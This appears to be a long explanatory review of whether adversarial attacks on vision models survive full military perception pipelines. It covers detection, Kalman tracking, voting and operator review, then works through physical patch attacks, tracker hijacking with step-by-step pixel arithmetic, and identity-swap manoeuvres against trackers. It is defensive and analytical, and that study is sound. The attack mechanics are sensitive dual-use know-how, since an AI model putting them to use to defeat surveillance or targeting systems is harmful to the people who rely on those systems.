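# Do attacks that fool an image classifier also fool a complete military perception system?

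## From a single image to a military decision: the stages of a perception system

A perception system takes in sensor data and produces a list of objects, with the type, position and motion of each. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video and satellite images for vehicles, to keep a camera on a moving object and, in some weapons, to steer the final approach to a target. The part that processes the images is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

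In 2013 two groups of researchers independently showed how to calculate small changes to an input that make a machine learning model err. This led to a large literature. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning of every kind between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the research on images tests one network on one picture at a time. A military system processes a picture much further before anyone acts on it, and this processing can remove an error or make it worse.

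### Classifiers, detectors and patches

A classifier assigns one label to an image or to a cropped region of it. Given a photograph of a truck, it returns "truck" and a score. A detector must find every object in a frame, draw a box around each and label each box. Surveillance video requires a detector because nobody has cropped the truck out in advance.

A perturbation is a change to the input, computed to make the model err. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score, then changes the pixels in the direction that makes an error more likely. An attacker who knows the model completely can do this directly, which is called a white-box attack. In one form of black-box attack, an attacker without that knowledge builds a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it and hopes that it also fools the target. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial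 Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report for the RAND Corporation by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, opens with the stock example of a 3D-printed turtle with a computed pattern on its shell, which a vision model labelled a rifle.

To edit the pixels of an enemy's drone feed, an attacker would first have to break into the enemy's network, and an intruder with that access could do more serious damage in other ways. Military concern is therefore mostly with perturbations that the camera captures from the scene. An adversarial patch is one way to create them. It is a pattern printed or painted on a physical surface, such as a truck's roof or the ground beside it, and it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. NIST explains that detectors make this harder because the attacker must defeat the model in many candidate boxes of different sizes, rather than in a single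 cropped image.

### One truck, filmed by a drone

Suppose a drone films a road at 30 frames per second and a truck drives into view. The most common public design for tracking the truck is called tracking-by-detection. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a very simple version, known as SORT. Trackers of this kind are still in use, and *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) reviews five of them, including SORT.

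**Detection.** The detector processes each frame independently. For the truck, it returns a box, a label and a score. SORT passes only detections that score above 50 percent to its tracker. The tracker uses only the positions and sizes of the boxes, so it cannot detect an odd pattern on the truck's roof.

**Prediction.** A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position and velocity. In the SORT tracker, it consists of seven numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, the box's area, its ratio of width to height, and the rates at which the first three are changing. Before matching tracks to the boxes in a new frame, SORT predicts where each object will be, assuming constant velocity. If the truck's centre was at pixel 600 and moving 4 pixels per frame, the predicted position is pixel 604.

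**Association.** The tracker then works out which new box belongs to which track. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Say the truck's box is 40 pixels long and 20 high, and the detector puts its centre at 608. The forecast and the detection share 720 square pixels out of a combined 880, an IoU of 0.82. When there are many vehicles, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the best total overlap. SORT rejects any pair whose overlap falls below a set minimum, and it does not use labels to match boxes.

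**Correction.** The forecast was 604 and the measurement is 608, and neither is exactly right. A Kalman filter is a rule for mixing the two:

new estimate = forecast + gain × (measurement − forecast)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that the filter keeps recalculating. The less certain the forecast is compared with the measurement, the higher the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the new position is 606. The filter also adjusts the velocity, because a truck measured ahead of its forecast position is probably moving faster than the filter had estimated. If that adjustment is a quarter of the gap, the velocity rises from 4 to 5 pixels per frame and the next forecast is 611.

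If the truck then passes under a tree and the detector returns nothing, the tracker has no measurement to combine with its forecast, so it continues the forecast to 611, 616 and 621. This is useful while the truck is hidden, but any error in the estimated velocity pushes the forecast further off with every frame until a new detection corrects it.

**Starting and deleting a track.** Detectors occasionally miss real objects or report ones that aren't there, so trackers use two thresholds to limit the effect of these mistakes. The hit count, H, is the number of consecutive detections needed before the tracker starts a track. The reserved age, R, is the number of consecutive missed frames after which it deletes one. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.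 Bewley and colleagues instead set the equivalent of R to one frame, partly because assuming constant velocity predicts real motion poorly. In their tracker, a truck that disappears and reappears gets a new identity and loses its history.

**Voting.** A system can also use several frames to decide what the truck is, for example by taking a majority vote or by accepting a detection in any single frame. The second rule misses fewer trucks but raises more false alarms. The benefit of either rule depends on whether errors in different frames are independent, which was the central question in a 2017 dispute.

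**Sensor fusion.** The system may combine the drone's camera with other sources. The scenario that Zhang and colleagues worked out with their Pentagon sponsor has three sources: an optical camera, a synthetic aperture radar (which builds images from radar pulses and works at night), and intercepted signals. The simplest way to settle a disagreement among them is a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prefer a shared model of the objects in the scene. The system matches each new detection, from any sensor, against the objects already in the model, whatever their current labels.

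**Operator review and action.** In the same scenario, analysts can look at only a small part of the incoming data, so they check the positive detections. This protects against acting on a false alarm but doesn't help with a truck the system missed, because no analyst receives that footage. After the check, someone sends another aircraft for a closer look, passes the position to an artillery unit, or drops the matter. If the system's output steers the camera or vehicle directly, the action changes the next images, which engineers call a closed loop.

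### What counts as a successful attack

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, which is a false negative. An appearing attack makes it report something that is absent or is really something else, which is a false positive. Zhang and colleagues call these stealth and deception, and note that deception could produce enough false alarms to tie up the analysts who have to check them, until the defender gives up on the AI system. The stages affect the two attacks unequally. An attacker needs H detections in a row to start a false track but must suppress R of them to erase an existing one, and R is ten times H under the settings quoted above.

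An attack's per-frame success rate is the share of single frames in which it fools the model. An attack succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole system does, for example when a car fails to stop, a drone loses its target, or a battery fires at the wrong aircraft. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *SoK*, a survey of security research on self-driving cars. Component-level evaluation covers only the model under attack, while system-level evaluation covers the full chain of software and the closed loop, in a simulator or a real vehicle. They explain that a model's error need not become the car's error, because the car may still be too far away for the missed object to matter, or a later module such as tracking may tolerate the miss.

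Only about a quarter of the works in the survey included any test of the complete system. For attacks on camera object detection, the most heavily studied target, the figure was 7.4 percent. Almost all attack papers in neighbouring fields such as drone security tested the whole system, so the difficulty of the experiments cannot fully explain why so few of the surveyed works did.

A per-frame rate of 90 percent might therefore affect the final decision a great deal or very little. On one view, the later stages filter out the detector's errors. H discards a brief false alarm, R bridges a brief miss, a second sensor contradicts the first, and a person catches the rest. Jia and colleagues describe H and R as serving this purpose for ordinary detector errors. On the other view, the later stages depend on the detector's output and have no independent way to check it. A wrong velocity then persists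 in the forecast after the detector has recovered, and the same R that keeps a real truck's track alive under a tree also keeps a false track alive. The filtering view also assumes that errors are short and scattered, which is reasonable for random noise but much less so for a pattern that stays on the roof in every frame.

An accident that involved no attacker shows why the pessimistic view should be taken seriously. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of the official investigation, the software changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each change erased the record of where she had been. The software also assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still. So when it finally labelled her correctly, it had too little history to predict that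 she would cross the car's path. The downstream rule for handling label changes had turned a small classifier fault into a fatal one. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and according to the investigators, the new version would have avoided the collision.

### Which stages military systems use

Overhead surveillance is the best publicly documented use, and most of the public record concerns Project Maven. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, describes its core function as object detection in imagery and video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery side in 2023. NGA's public page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, says its models should match or beat people at detection,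 classification and tracking, and that Maven's detections flow into several other platforms. Human experts verify the objects that the system highlights, according to Business Today's *Inside Project Maven*. Similar software runs closer to the sensor. Burgess (2026), in *Overwatch Imaging’s ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, reports a vendor's description of a product that works between the crew and the camera on some drones and Navy aircraft.

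A think-tank expert quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) calls Maven "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and information on troops. Putting several sources on one map is useful, but it is not the same as automatically checking one sensor against another, and it is unclear from public accounts how much of that checking Maven does. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, told The Cipher Brief that he wanted several overlapping sources behind every identification, and described this as work in progress. He also said that in an image from space, the object of interest fills about 0.02% of the view.

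Satellite images may not pass through every stage. A satellite that passes once delivers only a few stills, so a tracker that needs six consecutive frames can't use them. That leaves fewer stages that could stop a model's error before it reaches an analyst, who may have little time to check it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Whitworth's account of an exercise in which one targeting cell cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. He also said, in remarks that MeriTalk covered too, that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds per target, and ten people dividing the work would have 36 seconds per target.

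Camera-guided attack drones have fewer stages. Typically an operator picks the target on a screen, and onboard software then tracks it in a closed loop through the last part of the flight, often with a single camera and no further human check. Public documents contain very little about that software. NGA says it aims to supply computer-vision models to the armed services for autonomous systems, but it doesn't name the drones or the trackers.

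A Patriot air defence battery builds its tracks from radar returns, so a painted pattern is irrelevant. After detection, it has the same stages as the truck example, with tracks, automatic labels, and an operator who has little time to question them.

The settings that determine which of the two expectations holds are not public for any of these systems. NGA's page and the press accounts give no values for H or R, no voting rule, and no description of what happens when two sensors disagree. Overall performance is not public either. When reporters asked how Maven had performed in the war with Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment, Newsmax reported in April 2026. Most of the public evidence on complete systems comes from cars and commercial drones, which researchers can buy and test.

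## The 2017 dispute over moving cameras, and what combining frames can do

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks on vision systems might have little practical effect. They pointed out that earlier experimenters had photographed their printed perturbations from close up, often taking a single photo of each. A car films a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. If a perturbation works only within a narrow band of distances, the detector will find the sign in most frames, and a rolling majority vote over the frames will be correct.

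### The Illinois test

Lu and colleagues photographed real stop signs and used three standard methods to compute perturbations that made YOLO, a widely used detector, miss them. They chose large perturbations so that, if the attack failed, weak perturbations would not be the reason. They then printed the perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to simulate a full-size sign a few metres from a car.

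Of the three methods, the one that worked best at close range had cut YOLO's detection rate on the digital images to zero. On the photographs taken from 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29 percent of the altered signs and 65 percent of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres the effect almost disappeared, with YOLO finding 27 percent of the altered signs and 28 percent of the unaltered ones.

That second comparison is weaker than it looks because YOLO was already missing 72 percent of the ordinary signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. One pattern, which Lu and colleagues had computed against a separate road-sign classifier, even worked better from further away. It cut YOLO's detections by 30 percent at 0.5 metres and by 77 percent at 1.5 metres. They put this down to the pattern's coarser texture, which a camera can still pick up at a greater distance.

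Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames per second. The detector rarely made a mistake. On one approach it labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right, and they suspected that low resolution and ordinary detector error were to blame. They acknowledged that they had tested the effect of angle only in one small experiment, and that their attack wasted effort on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

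### Patterns computed for many views

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website, and agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2 percent restored the correct label. He could remove this weakness by computing the perturbation against many random rescalings at once.

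Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea into a general method called expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ that gets a high probability for the attacker's chosen label y. The new method looks for the x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ × average over t of [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

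In this formula, x is the original image and t is one way of viewing it, for example rotated by 10 degrees, slightly enlarged and a little darker. The attacker chooses the range of views from which t is drawn at random. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y for that view. The second term measures how different the altered and original objects look, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping them alike. At each step the computer draws a new batch of views, works out which changes to the pattern would raise the average, and makes a small change in that direction. Because of the logarithm, raising one view's probability from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as raising another's from 40 to 80 percent, so the optimisation strongly favours changes that improve the views where the attack is failing.

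For a solid object, the method renders each view in 3D and simulates lighting, camera noise and printing errors. This work produced the turtle that a vision model labelled a rifle. In 100 photos from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. In 100 photos of a printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, it chose espresso in 59 and baseball in 10.

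Making the attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible pattern, and the attack is not guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker chose. In the tests on flat images, the simulated zoom ran only from 0.9 to 1.4, while a stop sign's image grows tenfold as a car drives from 250 feet away to 25.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether altered road signs would fool a classifier as a car approached. They worried that simulated views miss some physical effects, so they combined simulation with photographs of real signs at different distances and angles. One attack covered the whole sign with a poster, and another used black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti. They drove towards each sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph and ran a road-sign classifier on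 every tenth video frame. It classified the sign as a speed limit in 100 percent of those frames with the poster and 84.8 percent with the stickers. Stickers designed for a second classifier worked in 87.5 percent.

Like their opponents, Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would take a majority vote over its frames. The two groups disagreed about whether most of those frames would be classified correctly.

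### From cropped signs to detectors

Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. In October 2017 the Illinois group, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Cropping a sign accurately and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes near and distant signs look much the same, which removes most of the variation the dispute was about. A detector places its own box imprecisely, so the pattern keeps shifting within it.

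Imprecise boxes are probably only part of the explanation. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their images at random instead, the share given the attacker's chosen label fell to 60 to 70 percent, but the classifiers still got the sign wrong in at least 90 percent of cases.

The results were compatible at this point. The Illinois group had shown that patterns computed for a single view fail against a detector on a moving car, while their critics had shown that patterns computed for many views still fool a classifier despite the movement, provided that the classifier is given an already cropped image.

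The two sides' results then moved closer together. In December, three of the four Illinois researchers published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented signs that did fool detectors. They made the signs by minimising the detector's average score for "stop sign" across frames from many videos. Only their most extreme pattern worked well once printed. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 37 percent of frames, compared with 74 percent for an ordinary sign nearby. The result also depended on the background. At close range, the detector missed a bright version of the sign in all 7 frames against trees but found it in 22 of 24 frames against the sky.

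Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their own method to YOLO v2 and filmed as they moved the camera toward the sign from 30 feet away until it left the picture. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5 percent of frames with the poster and 63.5 percent with stickers. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns, missed it in 40.2 and 18.9 percent, respectively. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN with full knowledge of the model. In indoor photos taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, the detector labeled one of their signs a person 87 percent of the time.

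So the answer to the question Lu and colleagues had left open was yes, at least with conspicuous patterns. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised the more practical objection that an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The military equivalent of the bag is a tarpaulin or camouflage net, so a patch is worth the trouble only if it does something they can't.

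### Distance and angle in recent tests

Later work has confirmed that physical attacks weaken as the view changes, but usually don't stop working. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved from beside a printed patch to 9 metres away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a patch worn by a person, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best head-on at 1 to 1.5 metres, and acceptably at 30 degrees to either side. However, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that performance varied erratically with distance, and suggested lighting and losses in the camera as possible causes.

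Attackers now optimise patches for changes in viewpoint. *AngleRoCL* (2025) trains patches to work from the side and scores them at every degree from −90 to 90. *AdvScene* (2026) evaluates a patch as an attacker would use it, fixed to one object while the viewpoint and distance change.

Most of these distances are a few metres, but a drone may film from kilometres away. The effect on the detector depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, so a large pattern and a long lens can make up for distance. The truck in the earlier tracking example was 40 pixels long. If the real truck is 8 metres long, each pixel covers 20 centimetres, and finer detail is lost.

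### Nine frames and a vote

Suppose a hiding attack fools the detector in 70 percent of frames, and the system combines nine frames before deciding whether a truck is there. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next.

If any one detection counts, the attacker must fool all nine frames. The chance of that is 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent. Under a majority vote, the attacker needs only five of the nine. Adding up the chances of fooling exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine frames gives

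Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k frames out of nine. The vote has raised the attacker's success from 70 percent to 90. If the attack fools only 30 percent of frames, the same sum comes to about 10 percent, and the vote protects the defender.

If the attack fools the classifier on either all nine frames or none of them, eight of the frames add no information, and the attack succeeds exactly as often as it does on a single frame.

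| Frames fooled | Rule | Success, independent errors | Success, all nine alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Any one detection counts | 4% | 70% |
| 70% | Majority vote | 90% | 70% |
| 30% | Any one detection counts | 0.002% | 30% |
| 30% | Majority vote | 10% | 30% |

If errors are independent from frame to frame, a majority vote raises the success rate of an attack that works in more than half of frames and lowers it for one that works in fewer. With the 2018 figures from Eykholt and colleagues, a nine-frame vote would raise the outdoor poster's success against YOLO from 72.5 to 93 percent, and lower it against Faster R-CNN, which the poster was not designed to fool, from 40.2 to 27 percent. Voting would thus help an attacker who has a copy of the model and hurt one who has to guess. Armed forces keep their models secret, so the second case may be more common, but an attacker could still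 get a copy if the model leaked or was publicly available.

The any-detection rule instead helps appearing attacks. A false target that fools the detector in only 30 percent of frames would have a 96 percent chance of being detected at least once in nine independent frames.

### Why a patch's errors come together

Treating frames as independent is a poor assumption for a patch that stays in view. Nine consecutive frames at 30 frames per second span about a quarter of a second. A car at 20 mph covers 2.4 metres in that time, so a sign 76 metres ahead grows by about 3 percent in the image. The pattern, light, background and network weights are the same and the angle has barely changed, so whatever made the detector miss the sign in the first frame is still present in the ninth.

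A 3 percent change could be enough to defeat the fragile perturbations of early 2017, since a 0.2 percent zoom defeated Athalye's adversarial cat image. Expectation over transformation removes this sensitivity by optimising a pattern to work across neighbouring views, and a pattern that does so will cause misses in consecutive frames. Lu and colleagues took several images of the same setting to distinguish ordinary detector errors from adversarial effects, because detector errors were "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent." That consistency undermines the same paper's case for voting across frames.

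The detections cluster too. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests on YOLO v2, the stickers failed mostly as they began to leave the picture, when the detector suddenly found the sign in frame after frame. A per-frame rate of 63.5 percent doesn't show this, because it gives the number of misses but not their order. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a more informative measure, how long a pedestrian wearing the patch stays undetected as the camera closes in from 20 metres. The order of misses matters a great deal for tracking. If a tracker deletes a track after 60 consecutive misses, independent errors at a 70 percent miss rate would give the attacker about one chance in two billion for any given run of 60 frames, while fully correlated errors would leave the chance at 70 percent.

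Real cases lie in between. Suppose the nine frames consist of three near-identical frames from each of three viewpoints, and the attack has an independent 70 percent chance of working at each viewpoint. It then succeeds 34 percent of the time if one detection is enough to defeat it, and 78 percent of the time against a majority vote. Under the any-detection rule, the defender does much worse than with nine independent frames, but much better than with nine copies of one frame.

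*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes comparing the detector's results on two video frames and treating a mismatch as a sign of attack. This should catch a pattern that fools the detector in only one of the frames, but not a patch that hides the truck in both.

How much a military system gains from extra frames therefore depends on how its camera moves. A drone diving at a truck is much like the car approaching the sign, because the target grows quickly and there is little time to collect different views. A surveillance drone circling at a constant distance sees the truck at a nearly constant size, which makes the attacker's job easier. But over a full orbit, it films the truck from every side and with the sun at different angles to the camera. Nine frames spread around that orbit would be much closer to independent than nine taken in a row.

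## Tracker hijacking: when the tracking stage blocks an attack and when it prolongs one

In 2019 Jia and colleagues attacked a detector and a tracker together, and believed they were the first to do so. They found that an ordinary attack, which hides an object from the detector, rarely fools the tracker, but that a slightly different attack needs only two or three frames, after which the tracker itself prolongs the effect.

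### Sixty misses in a row

With the settings quoted earlier (30 frames per second, H = 6 and R = 60), the tracker deletes a track only after 60 consecutive misses, and a single matching detection restarts the count. Jia and colleagues concluded that a hiding attack would have to fool the detector in more than 98 percent of frames, a rate no published attack had come near.

The 98 percent figure comes from dividing 59 by 60, so it describes an attack that fails about once every two seconds. If the frames are independent, even that attack would usually not cause 60 misses in a row, since the chance is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent.

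That is the chance for one particular stretch of two seconds. A car approaching a sign gives the attacker only a few such stretches, but a drone may watch a truck for an hour. If p is the miss rate, the average wait for the first run of n misses is

(1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p) frames

If a patch makes the detector miss the object in 98 percent of frames, the average wait for 60 misses in a row is 118 frames, or four seconds. At 90 percent the wait is three minutes, and at 70 percent it is about seven years. Long surveillance therefore gives a very good patch many more chances to succeed but makes almost no difference to a mediocre one.

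Real patches cause misses in clusters, so a patch with a 70 percent success rate could make the tracker delete the track much sooner, during one long run of missed detections. For the same reason, 98 percent is not a true threshold.

The protection also depends on R, and Jia and colleagues note that real systems often use values below the recommended 60. The table assumes independent frames. The drawback of a high R is that a track with no corresponding object survives longer, and the last column gives that survival time at 30 frames per second.

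| R | Chance of R misses in a row, 70% miss rate | 90% miss rate | 98% miss rate | Empty track survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 17% | 59% | 90% | 0.17 seconds |
| 30 frames | 0.002% | 4% | 55% | 1 second |
| 60 frames | 1 in 2 billion | 0.2% | 30% | 2 seconds |

This applies only to a truck that the tracker is already following. If the truck drives into view with a working patch, the tracker first needs six detections in a row to start a track. If the patch hides the truck in 70 percent of frames, the same formula gives an average wait of 1,958 frames, or 65 seconds. An ordinary truck that the detector finds in 90 percent of frames would have a track after about nine frames. H, which is meant to discard false alarms, also discards scattered detections of a truck that the patch hides only some of the time. Clustered detections would shorten the wait, because a viewing angle that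 defeats the patch tends to last longer than six frames. But an attacker on the ground can often fit the patch before the drone arrives, and then the 60-frame requirement doesn't apply.

Appearing attacks, which create a false target, are even easier. A false target that fools the detector in 70 percent of frames gets the six consecutive detections it needs after an average of 25 frames, or less than a second.

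### Giving a track a false velocity

Jia and colleagues avoided the 60-frame requirement by exploiting the step in which the tracker corrects its forecast. Their patch must make the detector lose the object's true box and, in the same frame, report a false box of similar size slightly to one side. The tracker finds no better candidate, so it matches the false box to the object's track and adjusts the track's position and velocity to fit it.

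The truck from the earlier tracking example is at pixel 600, moving 4 pixels per frame, and its box is 40 pixels long. Suppose the tracker accepts any match with an IoU of at least 0.3. Its forecast for the next frame is 604. The attacker erases the true box there and creates a false one at 584, which the tracker accepts because its IoU with the forecast box is 0.33. With the same gains as before (half the gap for position and a quarter for velocity), the new position estimate is 594 and the velocity estimate drops from 4 to −1, which means the tracker now estimates that the truck is reversing.

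For the next two frames, the attacker only has to erase the true box. The track drifts back to 593 and then 592, while the truck drives on to 608 and then 612. When the attack stops, the detector correctly finds the truck at 616, but the tracker's forecast is 591. The overlap is 0.23, so the tracker rejects the match. If the attack had stopped one frame earlier, the overlap would have been 0.33 and the tracker would have recovered the truck.

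After those three frames, the detector works perfectly, but the tracker keeps the false track until it has counted 60 misses. By then the track is at pixel 534 and the truck is at pixel 844, a gap of 62 metres if each pixel covers 20 centimetres. The truck has no track of its own until it has been detected six more times, and the tracker then gives it a new identity.

To choose the false box, Jia and colleagues look for the shift δ that solves

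maximise M(box + δ, track), subject to M ≤ L and IoU(box + δ, patch) ≥ m

M is the matching cost, which rises as the overlap between the box and the track falls, and L is the highest cost the tracker accepts. The attacker wants the worst match the tracker will still accept. The last condition keeps the false box over the patch, because a patch affects the detector most strongly in the area around it. A second optimisation then computes the pixels that erase one box and create the other. The attacker needs the false box only in the first frame, as in the truck example.

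### What the 2019 test found

Jia and colleagues drew 100 clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a large collection of dashcam videos, and picked 20 of them by hand. In ten, the patch was on a parked car and was meant to make it appear to pull out into the road. In the other ten, the patch was on a moving car ahead and was meant to make it appear to leave the road. The detector was YOLOv3, and the tracker combined a Kalman filter with IoU matching. They counted an attack as successful if, after it stopped, the tracker could no longer match the car's box to any existing track.

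On average the hijacking took two to three frames, and with three frames it succeeded nearly every time. One frame was enough in 30 or 50 percent of cases, depending on how much measurement noise the Kalman filter assumed. A comparison attack that only erased the box succeeded at most about 25 percent of the time unless it lasted for R frames. Those successes were largely luck, because they depended on events such as the camera car turning while the target was missing, which left the forecast in the wrong place when the target reappeared.

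Changing R doesn't solve the defender's problem. Jia and colleagues repeated the test with R = 5 and H = 2, and three frames were still enough for the attack to succeed. The lower R would end a false track after a sixth of a second, but an ordinary hiding attack could then delete a real track after five missed detections.

The two scenarios differ in how dangerous they are. The hijacked parked car leaves a phantom in the road for up to two seconds, long enough to trigger hard braking. The hijacked car ahead is missing for only 0.2 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed covers about 6 metres. Jia and colleagues suggest that this could cause a crash, but they didn't connect the tracker to a vehicle or a driving simulator, so their test doesn't show whether it would. In surveillance, losing the object's identity could matter more than the brief gap in tracking. An analyst who has marked one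 truck as carrying a missile would see that mark move along an empty stretch of road while the truck drove on as a new, unmarked object.

The evidence for the attack is also entirely digital. Jia and colleagues edited the patch area in recorded video and could compute a new pattern for each frame, but a printed pattern can't change between frames. If it kept creating a false box at the same distance from the truck, the Kalman filter would eventually settle on the truck's true speed, with the position a little off, and would probably recover the truck when the patch stopped working. A printed patch would therefore have to start and stop working at the right moments. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original group, in follow-up work, questioned whether one patch could reliably erase one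 box and create another. It also notes that the 2019 test had only one tracked object in the scene.

### Trackers that compare appearance

Many newer trackers also store a description of what each object looks like, in the form of a list of numbers computed by a neural network. They match boxes to tracks using a combined cost:

cost = w × difference in position + (1 − w) × difference in appearance

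The weight w sets how much position counts. Comparing each box with the stored description ought to make hijacking harder, because a shifted box contains the wrong part of the picture and should no longer match.

*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on two pedestrian trackers. FairMOT compares position and appearance, while ByteTrack, as tested, used only position. The attack waits until two people overlap in the image, then alters the pixels so that the tracker swaps their identities. Against FairMOT, it makes each person's appearance description resemble the one stored for the other and shifts both bounding boxes. Against ByteTrack, it only shifts the boxes.

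On three public sets of pedestrian video, the attack succeeded against 91 to 96 percent of eligible people with FairMOT and 90 to 95 percent with ByteTrack, and needed about four frames on average. People were eligible if they sufficiently overlapped someone else at some point, as about 80 percent did in most scenes. FairMOT's comparison of appearance gave no visible protection. The attack worked on FairMOT at least 90 percent of the time even when Lin and colleagues left out the part that alters appearance.

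The exchange can last until the end of the video because of how FairMOT updates its stored description of each person. After each match, it mixes the new appearance into the old one so that it can still recognise someone who turns around or walks into shade. After a wrong match, it mixes in the wrong person's appearance. After a few frames, the wrong person matches the stored description better than the right person does, so the tracker does not switch back.

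The same experiments also weaken the 2019 finding that tracking protects against attacks that only hide an object. Such attacks succeeded 62 to 93 percent of the time against people, compared with at most 25 percent for the cars in the 2019 clips. Lin and colleagues allowed no more than 20 attacked frames, and trackers of this kind typically keep a lost track for about 30, so track deletion is unlikely to explain the difference. Crowding is a more likely reason, because when one person's box disappears, a neighbour's box may be close enough for the tracker to assign it to the missing person's track. Vehicles well apart on an open road resemble the 2019 clips, but a convoy or a crowded vehicle park is more like the pavement scenes.

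Appearance would probably help even less from the air, where the network has little to distinguish two trucks of the same model that are each 40 pixels long. Wang and colleagues similarly say that low resolution and awkward camera angles in surveillance footage can leave the tracker with only motion to rely on.

### Swapping identities without a patch

Wang and colleagues went further and left the image alone. Their attacker simply moves in a way that confuses the tracker. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost, so two objects A and B exchange identities when

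d(A, track B) + d(B, track A) < d(A, track A) + d(B, track B)

where d is the mismatch between a detected box and a track's forecast. In one manoeuvre, the attacker comes up quickly behind the target and brakes hard. The tracker assumes constant velocity, so its forecast for the attacker runs on and lands near the target. The cheapest pairing overall may then give the attacker's identity to the target.

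In a driving simulator, computer-controlled attackers succeeded every time against SORT and up to 93 percent of the time against five newer trackers, three of which compare appearance. People performing the manoeuvres by eye in the real world succeeded at most 45 percent of the time, even though the success criterion was looser, requiring an identity to pass in only one direction.

Making the detector more robust would not help against this attack, because the detector is already right in every frame. The attack also requires no printed pattern and no access to the model. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the camera's position and angle, which is reasonable for a fixed street camera but much less so for a drone several kilometres away. Still, convoy drivers who repeatedly closed up and braked could cause some swaps without knowing anything about the drone.

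### Trackers with a learned memory

Some recent trackers use a neural network in place of the Kalman filter that hijacking exploits. The network carries a learned summary of each object from one frame to the next and does the matching itself. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these trackers on video of pedestrians, using a standard score out of 100 that combines detection and tracking accuracy. In crowded scenes, the 2019 hijacking method lowered the score of one tracker, MOTRv2, only from 59.6 to 58.3, but lowered the score of another, MeMOTR, by 12 points.

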